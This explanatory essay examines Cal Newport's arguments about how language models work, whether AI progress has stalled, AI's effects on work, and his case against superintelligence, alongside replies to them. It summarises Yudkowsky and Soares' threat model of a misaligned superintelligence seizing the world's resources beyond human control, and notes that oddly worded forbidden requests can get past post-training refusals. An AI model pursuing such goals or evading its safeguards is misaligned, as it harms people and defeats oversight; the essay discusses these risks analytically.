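# Cal Newport's views on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

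## Who Cal Newport is and how he explains language models

Cal Newport is a computer scientist at Georgetown University who also writes for *The New Yorker* and hosts the podcast *Deep Questions*. Since 2023 he has argued that large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are useful but limited tools. Some researchers and company leaders expect these programs to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and then to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. Newport does not think superintelligence is near.

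Newport received his doctorate from MIT in 2009 with a thesis on computing over unreliable radio channels, joined Georgetown in 2011 and became a full professor in 2024, according to his curriculum vitae (2025). He works on the theory of distributed systems, in which many computers must cooperate over imperfect networks, and his website describes a particular interest in "what can and cannot be solved in challenging settings". He brings a similar interest to his writing on AI, where he often reasons from how a system works to what it can never do. He is better known to general readers for his books on focused work, including *Deep Work* (2016) and *Slow Productivity* (2024). He started his podcast, Deep Questions, in 2020. By March 2026 it had a regular segment called AI Reality Check, in which he examines a recent claim about AI, usually on Thursdays according to the podcast's episode list.

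### Tables of scholars

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In November 2025, Newport explained to his listeners how this works in an episode called *The Case Against Superintelligence*. The text passes through a stack of layers, and he pictures each layer as a long table of scholars. The scholars at each table receive a sheet of paper with the text in the middle, look for patterns, write notes around the text and pass the sheet to the next table, so later tables can use earlier notes. His example is the unfinished sentence "Cal is a". Scholars at the early tables note that this is a description and that it concerns Cal. Those at a later table decide that an adjective should follow, others check their records on Cal, and the final output is "dork" (actually a noun).

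In the real program, the notes are numbers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and each layer changes the values. In a July 2026 episode, *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?* (in StationLM's transcript), Newport likens the result to a printed page of the Talmud, where commentary surrounds a small block of text. He adds that GPT-3, the last major OpenAI model with a published design, had 96 layers. Each layer includes a mechanism called self-attention, which lets one token's vector use information from other tokens' vectors.

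The model learns the scholars' rules through training; nobody writes them. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, engineers start with random numbers. They cut off a human-written passage partway and have the model guess the next word. An algorithm called back-propagation then works backward through the layers, adjusting the numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. After hundreds of billions of repetitions or more, the guesses become very good. A model trained on many passages like "two plus three equals" will guess better if part of its circuitry can add, and Newport accepts that large models pick up "complicated logics" and fairly good reasoning in this way.

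Pre-training alone produces a program that continues text, sometimes in dark or useless directions. Developers therefore add post-training, which Newport calls tuning. They run sample requests through the model alongside good or bad answers and adjust the model's numbers toward the good ones and away from the bad. With enough examples, a question about suicide will tend to produce a hotline number. The method is imprecise because nobody knows exactly what the model has learned. A user who words a forbidden request oddly enough can often still get an answer.

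Even after this training, each run of the model produces only one token. To get a full reply, someone has to write an ordinary program that calls the model, adds the new token to the text and calls the model again until the answer is complete. Newport calls this the control program, and he calls the combination of program and model an AI agent. A chatbot is the most familiar kind. In more ambitious agents, the control program prompts the model for the next step, runs the command it returns, feeds in the result and prompts it again. Much of Newport's later argument depends on this division. He says that the model only guesses tokens and that the control program is code a person wrote and can read, so no part of the agent could contain an alien intention. He therefore considers agents unpredictable rather than uncontrollable.

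### The sandwich in the VCR

Newport had worked out most of this picture by April 2023, when *The New Yorker* published *What Kind of Mind does ChatGPT have?* The essay opens with Thomas Ptacek, a software developer who asked ChatGPT to explain, in the style of the King James Bible, how to remove a peanut-butter sandwich from a VCR. ChatGPT wrote six fluent paragraphs, and Ptacek wrote that he could not be cynical about a technology capable of this. Others were alarmed, including Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had just warned in *The New York Times* of "an alien intelligence". Newport responds by having the reader invent such a program from scratch, to see whether a mind emerges in the process.

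Newport starts with an experiment that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1948. Shannon wrote down "the", opened a book at random, read until he found "the", and copied the word after it, which was "head". He then looked for "head" on another random page, and so on. The output is nonsense, but slightly grammatical. Matching the last four words instead of one gives better sentences, and with *Frankenstein* as the source the result even sounds Gothic. But exact matches for long phrases soon run out, so Newport replaces searching with voting. Every occurrence of "had a small" in the source texts counts as a vote for the word that follows it. Near matches such as "had a little" count for less. The program then picks the next word at random, favoring words with more votes.

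This produces natural prose that is unrelated to the user's request. Newport next adds rules that detect features of the request and adjust the votes. One user had asked for a *Seinfeld* scene in which Jerry must learn bubble sort, an elementary sorting algorithm. Suitable rules would strengthen the votes from sitcom scripts and computer-science texts, and finer rules would favour words from real jokes within real scripts. No team could write enough rules to cover every request, so the program has to find its own. It starts with random rules. Given "to be or not to", it outputs "dog", compares this with the "be" that Shakespeare wrote, and adjusts its rules slightly. Newport compares each adjustment to removing one peg from the Plinko board on *The Price Is Right*. The numbers that define GPT-3, which result from a vast number of these adjustments, would fill hundreds of thousands of books.

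He draws several conclusions from the exercise, some better supported than others. He concludes that ChatGPT imitates rather than creates, because it "copies, manipulates, and pastes together" what people have written. His evidence is that its biblical advice was to pry the sandwich loose with a knife, which would do little for something jammed in a narrow slot. Newport infers that ChatGPT had no internal model of a stuck sandwich for testing solutions. He also concludes that ChatGPT is not conscious, since he says consciousness requires a constantly updated sense of oneself in a changing world. ChatGPT's network does not change once training ends, and it keeps no memory of past conversations. It also runs as many copies spread over many processors, so it hardly makes sense to speak of a single entity. He allows that superintelligent AI might be a real threat, but says it will not take the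 form of a large language model, a kind of program he calls "incapable of hatching diabolical plans".

The weak point in Newport's argument is the step from word-voting to imitation. Voting is a teaching device, and Newport says the real network does only something like a jumbled, condensed version of it. Once the program finds its own rules, nothing in the construction limits what they can be. A rule that tracked where an object was and what would happen if someone pulled it would help guess the next word in many texts. Whether a given model contains such rules has to be tested by experiment. The knife problem was an experiment of a sort, but it tested one early model on one problem, and Newport concedes the general point in his 2025 remarks about arithmetic circuits.

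### Can a word guesser look ahead?

A year later Newport made a narrower and more testable claim. *Can an A.I. Make Plans?* (2024), also in *The New Yorker*, begins with chess. Clips of ChatGPT making illegal moves, such as moving a pawn backward, were common online, but many came from the older GPT-3.5 model, and a user of the forum LessWrong had written up the game as a case study in the chatbot's hidden capabilities. Chess is a standard example of planning. A player imagines a move, the reply and the resulting position, and compares several such futures before moving.

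Newport's own summary of the essay gives a smaller example. Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and his team gave GPT-4 the equation 7×4 + 8×8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The total has to rise by 14. Changing the 7 moves it in steps of 4 and changing either 8 moves it in steps of 8, so neither can add exactly 14. Changing the 4 moves it in steps of 7, so turning the 4 into a 6 works, since 42 + 64 = 106. People solve this by trying changes in their heads and seeing how the sum is affected. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. When asked for a poem whose last line reversed the words of its first, it opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" without checking, as a poet would, how the line read backward, so it had to close with gibberish.

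Newport traces these failures to the architecture, which he calls "static and feedforward". Text passes through the layers once, in one direction, and nothing in the network changes as it does. The model therefore cannot try a possibility, check the outcome, and go back to try another. He concludes that a language model will never gain true planning, however large it is or however intensively it is trained.

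Newport still considered a planning machine possible, because other kinds of AI program do simulate the future. A conventional chess engine, for instance, generates possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions. Newport reported growing efforts to combine such planners with language models, and he advised readers to worry less about the size of any one model than about "how smartly we can combine many different types of digital cognition". Such combinations might produce a machine like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

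A reader commenting on his summary objected that although producing a single token is feedforward, the token then joins the input for the next run, which creates a loop. ChatGPT can write out a plan step by step and then follow it, and developers can give the model software functions for storing notes or retracting text that turns out not to help. The objection is correct. It also separates two ways a model might plan, silently within a run or in writing across many runs.

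### Planning inside the model

Researchers have looked for silent planning directly. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published work that it compared to building a microscope for AI. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes ten case studies in which Anthropic's researchers traced activity through the network and isolated the pathways, or circuits, behind particular responses. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned in multiple hidden steps and planned its poetry, according to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face.

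In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), researchers took each word in Claude's vocabulary and found the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. They named the collection of patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, a mathematical object that records how small changes in a system's inputs affect its outputs. They could see which words were active inside the model at any moment. They could also replace one pattern with another of equal strength and see how the output changed.

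When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, the pattern for the rhyme word is already active at the start of the line that ends with it. If researchers replace it with the pattern for a different word, the whole line changes. In another test, the prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active partway through the layers, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. That is hard to explain if the model pastes together stored sentences about France.

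The same study is relevant to whether word prediction limits what a model can compute. The J-space already exists after pre-training, before post-training turns the model into an assistant, so training to predict the next word was enough to produce it.

These swaps are better evidence than a correlation, because changing the pattern changes the result. But they come from a company studying its own product, and a rhyme word at the end of one line is a modest plan. The couplet experiment does not show Claude comparing several possible futures and choosing among them, the way a chess player does.

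Newport answered within ten days, in the July episode. He praised the research but called its presentation disingenuous, and he quoted a University of Illinois researcher who said that work of this kind went back to 2022. He said the findings confirmed what he had been writing since 2023, that layers add notes and later layers use them. His main example was a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the sun. The researchers found notes for "Mars" and "color" inside the model, and when they replaced Mars with Earth, the answer changed from red to blue. Newport asked how else such a program would work.

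His claim about the mechanism is fair, since the 2023 essay does describe layers that annotate the text with summaries for later layers. But the note about Mars concerns words already on the page. His 2024 argument leaves little room for notes about words still to come, such as a rhyme word chosen in advance. He also told listeners that the process is all feedforward and that "nothing is saved" once a token is out. This is true of the network's fixed numbers but not of an answer in progress, because self-attention gives each new token access to the vectors computed for earlier ones. A plan formed at the start of a line therefore remains available until the end of it.

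His complaint about tone has some basis. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) noted that the research paper used the word "conscious" more than 200 times, though Anthropic says that its results do not show whether Claude feels anything. But the comparison with human brains has serious defenders. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) saw several close similarities between the J-space and the workspace that their theory places in the human brain. The dispute about planning can be settled without resolving this one.

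### Planning on the page

The central point of Newport's 2024 argument is sound. A model with 96 layers can carry out at most 96 layers' worth of successive steps before it must output a token, so it can't solve a problem that needs a longer chain of dependent steps in one run. This limit disappears once the model writes down its working. Each token becomes part of the input to the next run, so a thousand tokens of working allow a chain up to a thousand times as long.

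In early 2024 users got this effect by asking a chatbot to think step by step. Later that year OpenAI released o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length, and other developers followed. In the usual method, the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, writing out its working at length. Training strengthens the kinds of working that lead to right answers, including checking a result and abandoning an approach that has failed. For the equation above, a model can write that changing an 8 to a 9 gives 100, which is too low, and that changing it to a 10 gives 108, which is too high, so changing an 8 won't work. It can then try changing the 4, get 99 with a 5, and reach 106 with a 6. A static, feedforward network produced every token of that passage, but the passage as a whole simulates alternatives, which is the ability Newport said was missing. Models trained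 to reason this way have since proved mathematical theorems that had been open.

Newport could reply that the iteration belongs to the control program, so the agent plans and the model still does not. That is right by his definitions, but it makes his claim much less interesting. The relevant part of the control program only appends a token and calls the model again, and it contains no arithmetic or chess. The model's output determines what to try, how to judge the result and when to stop, which is very different from the separate planning engine he expected someone to add. Written search is still clumsy compared with purpose-built search, since a chess engine can examine a huge number of positions in the time a language model takes to write out a few.

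### What is left of the two essays

Newport's description of the machinery has held up well. Deployed models still produce one token at a time from numbers that stay fixed while they run, and ordinary code still surrounds them. His warning about being dazzled by style has, if anything, gained support. When Anthropic's researchers deleted the active contents of the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, Claude still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Much of what a chatbot does may well be the practised, automatic production of text that Newport described in 2023, and fluency is weak evidence that any reasoning went into an answer.

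Newport's point about memory holds only for the model on its own. A control program can save notes from one conversation and insert them in the next, so the people who build an agent decide whether it remembers anything. His advice to watch for combinations was half right. Agents that combine models with tools and other software did become important, but much of the planning ability came from further training of the language model itself.

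Newport's claims about what such a system can never do are the ones that fail. A model in which altering one pattern correctly redirects four different answers is not copying and pasting, and the 2024 claim that no amount of training would produce planning was wrong by the end of that year, in any sense that matters to a user. This also weakens the end of the first essay, where Newport assured readers that language models could not hatch diabolical plans because they only match patterns, though at a much larger scale than earlier programs did. Programs of the same basic design have since shown that they can plan, so people have to test a particular model to find out whether it is harmless.

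## Whether AI progress has stalled, and what AI does to work

By 2025 Newport's argument had moved from what language models can never do to how fast they were improving. A few days after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, *The New Yorker* published his essay *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argues that the industry had come to believe, because of one research result, that it could reach AGI by making language models bigger, and that this method had stopped working about a year earlier.

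### From scaling laws to GPT-5

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic) and others at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Many experts then thought that very large models would begin to memorize their training text and become less useful. Kaplan's team trained models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text kept falling as the models grew, following a power law. If data and computing power are plentiful, the error is roughly proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A model ten times larger therefore has about 84% of the error, and one a hundred times larger has about 70%.

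Newport calls this "an aggressive curve that resembles a hockey stick", which is misleading because each further improvement costs far more than the last. The law also covers only prediction error, so researchers had to build the models to find out what they could do. GPT-3 turned out to be far better than GPT-2 (Newport says it was ten times larger, but the real figure is over a hundred), and in 2023 GPT-4 was such an advance that Microsoft researchers titled a paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. When Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, wrote in 2022 that scaling laws were only observations and might not hold forever, famous people in the field ridiculed him.

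The trouble started with OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion. In spring 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was telling employees that it would be significantly better than GPT-4. By the fall, according to reporting in The Information that Newport cites, Orion beat the earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Elon Musk's company xAI then pre-trained Grok 3 on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and failed to pull clearly ahead of its competitors. Newport concludes that the scaling laws "worked until they didn't". The evidence shows that the products disappointed people, but not that the scaling laws failed, since prediction error can keep falling at the expected rate while users notice less and less difference.

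The companies turned to post-training. Newport compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his account, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and after that the engineers became mechanics. He describes o1, Claude 4 and Grok 4 as models improved this way, and he treats GPT-5 as an attempt to combine several such refinements in one product. GPT-5 wrote better code than its predecessors, and a YouTube reviewer got it to make an impressive chess game with Pokémon as the pieces. The same reviewer found that the older GPT-4o was better at making a video thumbnail and a party invitation. OpenAI published more than two dozen charts of GPT-5's gains, and Newport replies that nobody needed a chart to see that GPT-4 was a leap.

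He also distrusted the benchmarks for reasoning. Apple researchers had just reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero once puzzles became more than modestly complex, and a team at Arizona State University called the models' reasoning "a brittle mirage". Newport granted that souping up a Camry can make it much more useful, but "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari".

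### What he predicted

If Marcus and other moderate critics are right, Newport writes near the end of the essay, AI tools will improve steadily but gradually over the next few years. Many people will use them regularly for limited purposes, such as summarizing a report. Programming and academia will change dramatically, and a few occupations, such as voice acting, might almost disappear, but AI may not disrupt the job market on a large scale. Newport leaves room for a different outcome later, since Marcus thought that new techniques might produce AGI in the 2030s. Newport wanted governments to use the reprieve to write good regulations.

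Elsewhere Newport was firmer, and his line about the Ferrari is unconditional. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, his newsletter's version of the argument, he wrote that post-training seemed to lead to incrementally better products, without the large leaps that the executives' predictions required. Later that month he told NPR's Scott Detrow, in *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI*, that the industry had no route to mass automation of white-collar work "in the near future". He added that language models made too many mistakes for people to hand them control of software, so the expected revolution in AI agents had not come.

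### The record since

The remark about agents became outdated fastest. In October 2025 the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, as Rob Wiblin recounts, Karpathy called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin thought the evidence of acceleration was less decisive than it looked, because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. Much more evidence has arrived since.

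When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. The adapted setup evidently helped Astra a great deal, but even the standard scores are up from under 1% eight months earlier, which is hard to call incremental.

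The advances in mathematics were larger still. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many considered the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. Computers can calculate one, the determinant,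 quickly even for large tables. The AI proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the other, the permanent, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic but came closer than the public or professional forecasters. Newport's essay had also relayed two guesses at the size of the generative AI market. The technology analyst Ed Zitron called it "a fifty-billion-dollar market", and Marcus said fifty billion or maybe a hundred. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year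 by July 2026.

Newport was partly right about where progress would come from. Post-training became a main route to better models, and programming changed dramatically. But he was wrong about how far post-training would go, and the car comparison helps explain why. A mechanic works within limits that the factory set, but developers can keep giving a model harder problems as it learns to solve the easier ones, provided that a computer can check the answers. It is also doubtful that the companies gave up on building larger models. In May 2026 Newport himself described Anthropic's Mythos as a "truly massive" model, which fits poorly with his statement to NPR that making models bigger had stopped working across the board.

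### Tributaries or a rising tide

Newport replies that evidence of this kind shows success in particular fields rather than a general rise in intelligence. He made this argument most fully in *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?* (2026), an episode about a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives software tasks to human programmers and labels each task with the average time they take. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks, each inside a control program built for coding, called a harness. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This was 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about three hours.

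Newport considers this a well-designed benchmark that people misread. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do anything a person can do in 12 hours, or even any programming job of that length. METR warns that its times are closer to a new hire's than to those of an experienced employee who knows the code. The journalist Derek Thompson, who spoke to METR's staff, agrees that the chart does not measure whether AI can take over all human jobs. Newport makes one slip when he tells listeners that each figure refers to a particular task the model completed. METR instead estimates each figure by fitting a curve to the model's results on all the tasks and finding where it crosses a 50% success rate.

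Newport's explanation for the steep climb is more disputable. He credits post-training on code and, above all, the harnesses, which he calls "the story of the exponential leap". When the source code of Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, leaked, it contained a lot of hand-written logic, which reminded Newport of the expert systems of early AI research. But METR had compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own simpler harnesses early in 2026 and found that the commercial products had no clear advantage. If harnesses accounted for most of the leap, switching between them should have made a large difference.

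Newport's broader argument does not depend on the harnesses. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark pictured AI as rising water that gradually covers a landscape of human abilities. Newport instead compares AI's uses to tributaries that engineers explore one at a time, without knowing in advance how far each is navigable. AI has gone far in programming, but in his view that reveals little about whether it can manage someone's email. This is a reasonable warning, since a program can test code automatically but cannot easily test whether an email was tactful. However, his picture can accommodate any new success as one more tributary. ARC-AGI-3 tests the two pictures better than another coding score would, because its designers meant it to present unfamiliar problems, and the result favors Tegmark's picture.

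### His comments on mathematics

Later in May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. Erdős thought the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, no faster than n^(1 + c/log log n), where the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that.

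Newport sent his assessment to Marcus, who published it in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. He was impressed that a model reasoning in writing had managed this without the intricate scaffolding that most such systems use, which is hard to reconcile with what he had said about harnesses a week earlier. But he did not think the model was smarter than mathematicians. They had mostly believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture, while the model persistently extended known techniques to disprove it. Mathematicians then extracted the idea from a long transcript and rewrote it as a short proof. Newport compared the model to the software that helped architects design more daring buildings, such as Frank Gehry's Stata Center at MIT, where Newport had studied. He also asked why OpenAI would assign top researchers to academic mathematics, a tiny market, if its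 model were generally brilliant.

In his podcast episode on the subject, summarized in Summify's *Did AI Just “Solve” Math?*, Newport said mathematics suits language models because it has a structured language, clear standards of correctness, plenty of training data and expert users who will put up with complicated tools. He expected the future to belong to systems that combine smaller models with proof checkers and control logic, like one from Google DeepMind that had solved 9 of 353 open problems. He also predicted that such tools would make mathematicians about twice as effective.

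Newport made these comments six months before the November proofs, and part of his explanation does not apply to them. Thomas Bloom, an expert on Erdős's problems whom Newport cites, had said that a proof of the conjecture would have been more incredible than a counterexample. Most experts already believed the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, and had spent decades trying to prove them. The models succeeded in the direction people had explored most, so human neglect can't explain their success. The comparison with architects' software still partly applies, since Alpöge is a mathematician and worked with Claude. The proofs also come from a field where, as Newport said, checking an answer is unusually easy.

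### Less strain, and less practice

Newport's writing about AI at work starts from a concern about how it affects the people who use it. For a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, *What Kind of Writer Is ChatGPT?*, he interviewed undergraduate and graduate students about their writing assignments. They were mostly discussing their drafts with the chatbot, rather than using it to plagiarize as many people feared at the time, and this often took longer than simply writing. Newport recalls in *Is AI Making Us Lazy?* that they were trying to reduce the moments of greatest mental strain rather than the total effort. Chatting turned the sharp spikes of concentration into "the smooth curves of a sine wave".

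He found support in a 2025 MIT Media Lab experiment, where people who wrote essays unaided showed stronger connectivity between brain regions than people who used ChatGPT. He sees nothing wrong with using AI to reduce the strain of writing email and routine reports, but he compares students who avoid that strain to recruits riding electric scooters on boot camp marches. The interviews can't show how common this gentler use is, and a professor who commented on the essay reported that many students just paste in the chatbot's answers.

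In September 2025 he applied the same idea to programmers in *What If AI Makes Us Less Productive?* (Newport, 2025), which discusses a METR trial of 16 experienced developers working on real tasks from their own open-source projects. METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Experts had predicted a gain of about 40%, and the developers felt 20 to 30% faster, but they were about 20% slower with AI. They spent less time coding and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. Newport calls this way of working "cybernetic collaboration". He argues that two people at a whiteboard help each other concentrate, while a chatbot gives its user constant breaks, which feel pleasant but slow the work down.

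The trial's most durable finding is the gap between how fast the developers felt and how fast they were. Newport's explanation is only one possibility, because even a developer who never lost concentration would spend time waiting for the program and correcting its mistakes. The trial also used tools from early 2025. METR began a follow-up later that year and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took about 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment.

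By May 2026 Newport was praising coding agents as impressive technology, and his worry had shifted from speed to skill. His episode on whether AI had conquered coding has a segment called "Skipping the struggle step", according to the Deep Questions episode list. That October he found stronger evidence on this point in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports a set of randomized experiments with 1,222 participants. The researchers gave people 12 fraction problems, with or without a chatbot that already had the answers, then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

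That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion if the chatbot answered for them. The rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start. The gap in correct answers shrank, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the other group, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. The harm appeared mainly among the 61% of AI users who said they had used it to get answers directly. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the two kinds of users may have differed to begin with.

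In *The Good Thing About Hard Things*, Newport (2026) was struck that the effect appeared within about ten minutes, when the effects of smartphones had taken years to show up in data. He rightly notes that nobody knows whether it lasts, and suggests that the participants might do better on another day if they knew from the start that they would get no help. But he writes that the researchers kept finding the same drop in persistence, and doesn't mention that the second result was weaker. His statement that hard thinking "quickly becomes intolerable" also goes well beyond what can be concluded from three fraction problems, on which participants earned nothing extra for correct answers.

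### Busywork and jobs

Newport thinks AI is more likely to make office jobs miserable than to eliminate them. In a June 2026 episode he warned of a "busyness singularity", in which language models speed up pseudo-productivity, his term for treating visible activity as a sign of useful work. If writing a message or a slide deck takes seconds, people can send far more of them, and their colleagues have to deal with them. The mechanism is plausible, and email had a similar effect, but so far this is a forecast.

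Newport has consistently doubted that AI will cause mass job loss. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. In April 2026 Newport concluded on his podcast that AI was not then taking entry-level jobs. Later that month he disputed a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, that models would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Some executives then softened their language. Altman said in May that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and Amodei began to speak of AI replacing large parts of jobs.

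The employment figures support Newport so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. US employers normally lay off several times that many people in one month. Goldman did see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimated that data-center construction employed 319,000 more people than the earlier trend implied.

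A count of layoffs leaves out the graduates whom companies never hire, and a national unemployment rate can stay low while one group of workers does badly. Amodei's five-year forecast also runs until 2030. Newport's case for calm in 2025 rested largely on the models being too unreliable to act on their own, and their reliability has improved much faster than the job market has changed. If large job losses still don't come, the reasons will have more to do with how companies organize work and how much of it they trust to software than with limits on what the models can do.

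## Newport's case against superintelligence, and the replies

A stall in AI progress in 2025 would not rule out superintelligence arriving later by some other route. Newport argues separately that nobody has good reason to expect it. He made this argument in November 2025, in the podcast episode with the tables of scholars and in a newsletter essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* In both he responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about rogue AI since the early 2000s.

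### The book and the interview

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behavior. They set up a training process, which produces a system that scores well, with whatever motives happened to produce the scores. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar carried energy, and people went on to invent sucralose, which satisfies the taste but supplies almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might similarly end up wanting something only loosely related to helpfulness. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would then use the world's matter and energy to get what it wanted, and that people could not stop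 it. Engineers could not learn from the failure, because nobody would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to halt the work.

They think the outcome is easy to foresee but the timing is hard, so they do not predict a date. They argue that machines can surpass people, since circuits run much faster than neurons, programs can be copied and a computer does not have to fit inside a skull. They offer this as an argument that superintelligence is possible, and they do not explain how to build it.

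Newport was answering Yudkowsky's interview with the podcast host Ezra Klein, not the book. Asked at the end of the episode whether he would buy the book, Newport said he didn't know and called such books "slogs" because they spend so long on one thought experiment. In the interview, Yudkowsky compared people to ants that builders kill unintentionally at a construction site. He wanted governments to gather AI chips into a limited number of supervised data centers, so that they could switch everything off if they were lucky enough to get a warning. Newport disputes Yudkowsky's account of how today's systems behave, but he is most galled that Yudkowsky takes the arrival of superintelligence for granted.

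### Fences for dinosaurs

In the essay, Newport pictures a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour discussing fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why anyone expects to clone one, and without a specific answer they would laugh the speaker out of the room. Newport thinks people who debate kill switches for superintelligent AI are in the same position, because no engineer can describe how to build such a machine. He also thinks the debate distracts from existing problems, such as deepfakes.

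The most thorough reply is a comment under Newport's essay by a safety researcher whom another reader addresses as Steven. He agrees that language models are not the path to superintelligence and that it will not arrive in the next five years. But he writes that human brains do things far beyond language models, using algorithms that nobody has yet discovered, not magic. If engineers ran those algorithms on chips, they could speed them up and scale them up enormously, and Steven thinks the result would be superintelligence even without recursive self-improvement. Another commenter objects that mind reading must also be physically possible, yet nobody is close to it. This is a fair limit on the argument, because we know from brains that such algorithms exist but have little idea how long it will take to find them.

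The dinosaur comparison has another weakness. Newport's own imaginary critic points out that "no one's trying to clone dinosaurs", whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) noted that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Steven adjusts the comparison to match. He imagines tens of thousands of experts spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, with almost all of them expecting to succeed eventually and some founders of the field warning of human extinction. In that case, he says, people should certainly be giving talks on fences.

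He also presses Newport to commit to a position. Newport could argue that superintelligence is impossible or certainly more than 20 years away, but if he thinks it might come sooner, Steven says, he should want people to prepare, as they do for retirement or for the climate of 2100. Steven guesses that the odds of superintelligence within 20 years are about even, and he accepts anything from 20% to 80% as reasonable. He adds that prominent researchers who doubt language models, including Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, also consider 20 years plausible. That fits poorly with Newport's suggestion that serious computer scientists outside Silicon Valley see no path to superintelligence.

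One reader answered that experts had also been wrong about self-driving cars, and that fusion power is always said to be 15 years away. Such failures are a reason to distrust the even odds, but they don't justify putting the chance near zero, particularly when recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low.

### Can a model write what it has never read?

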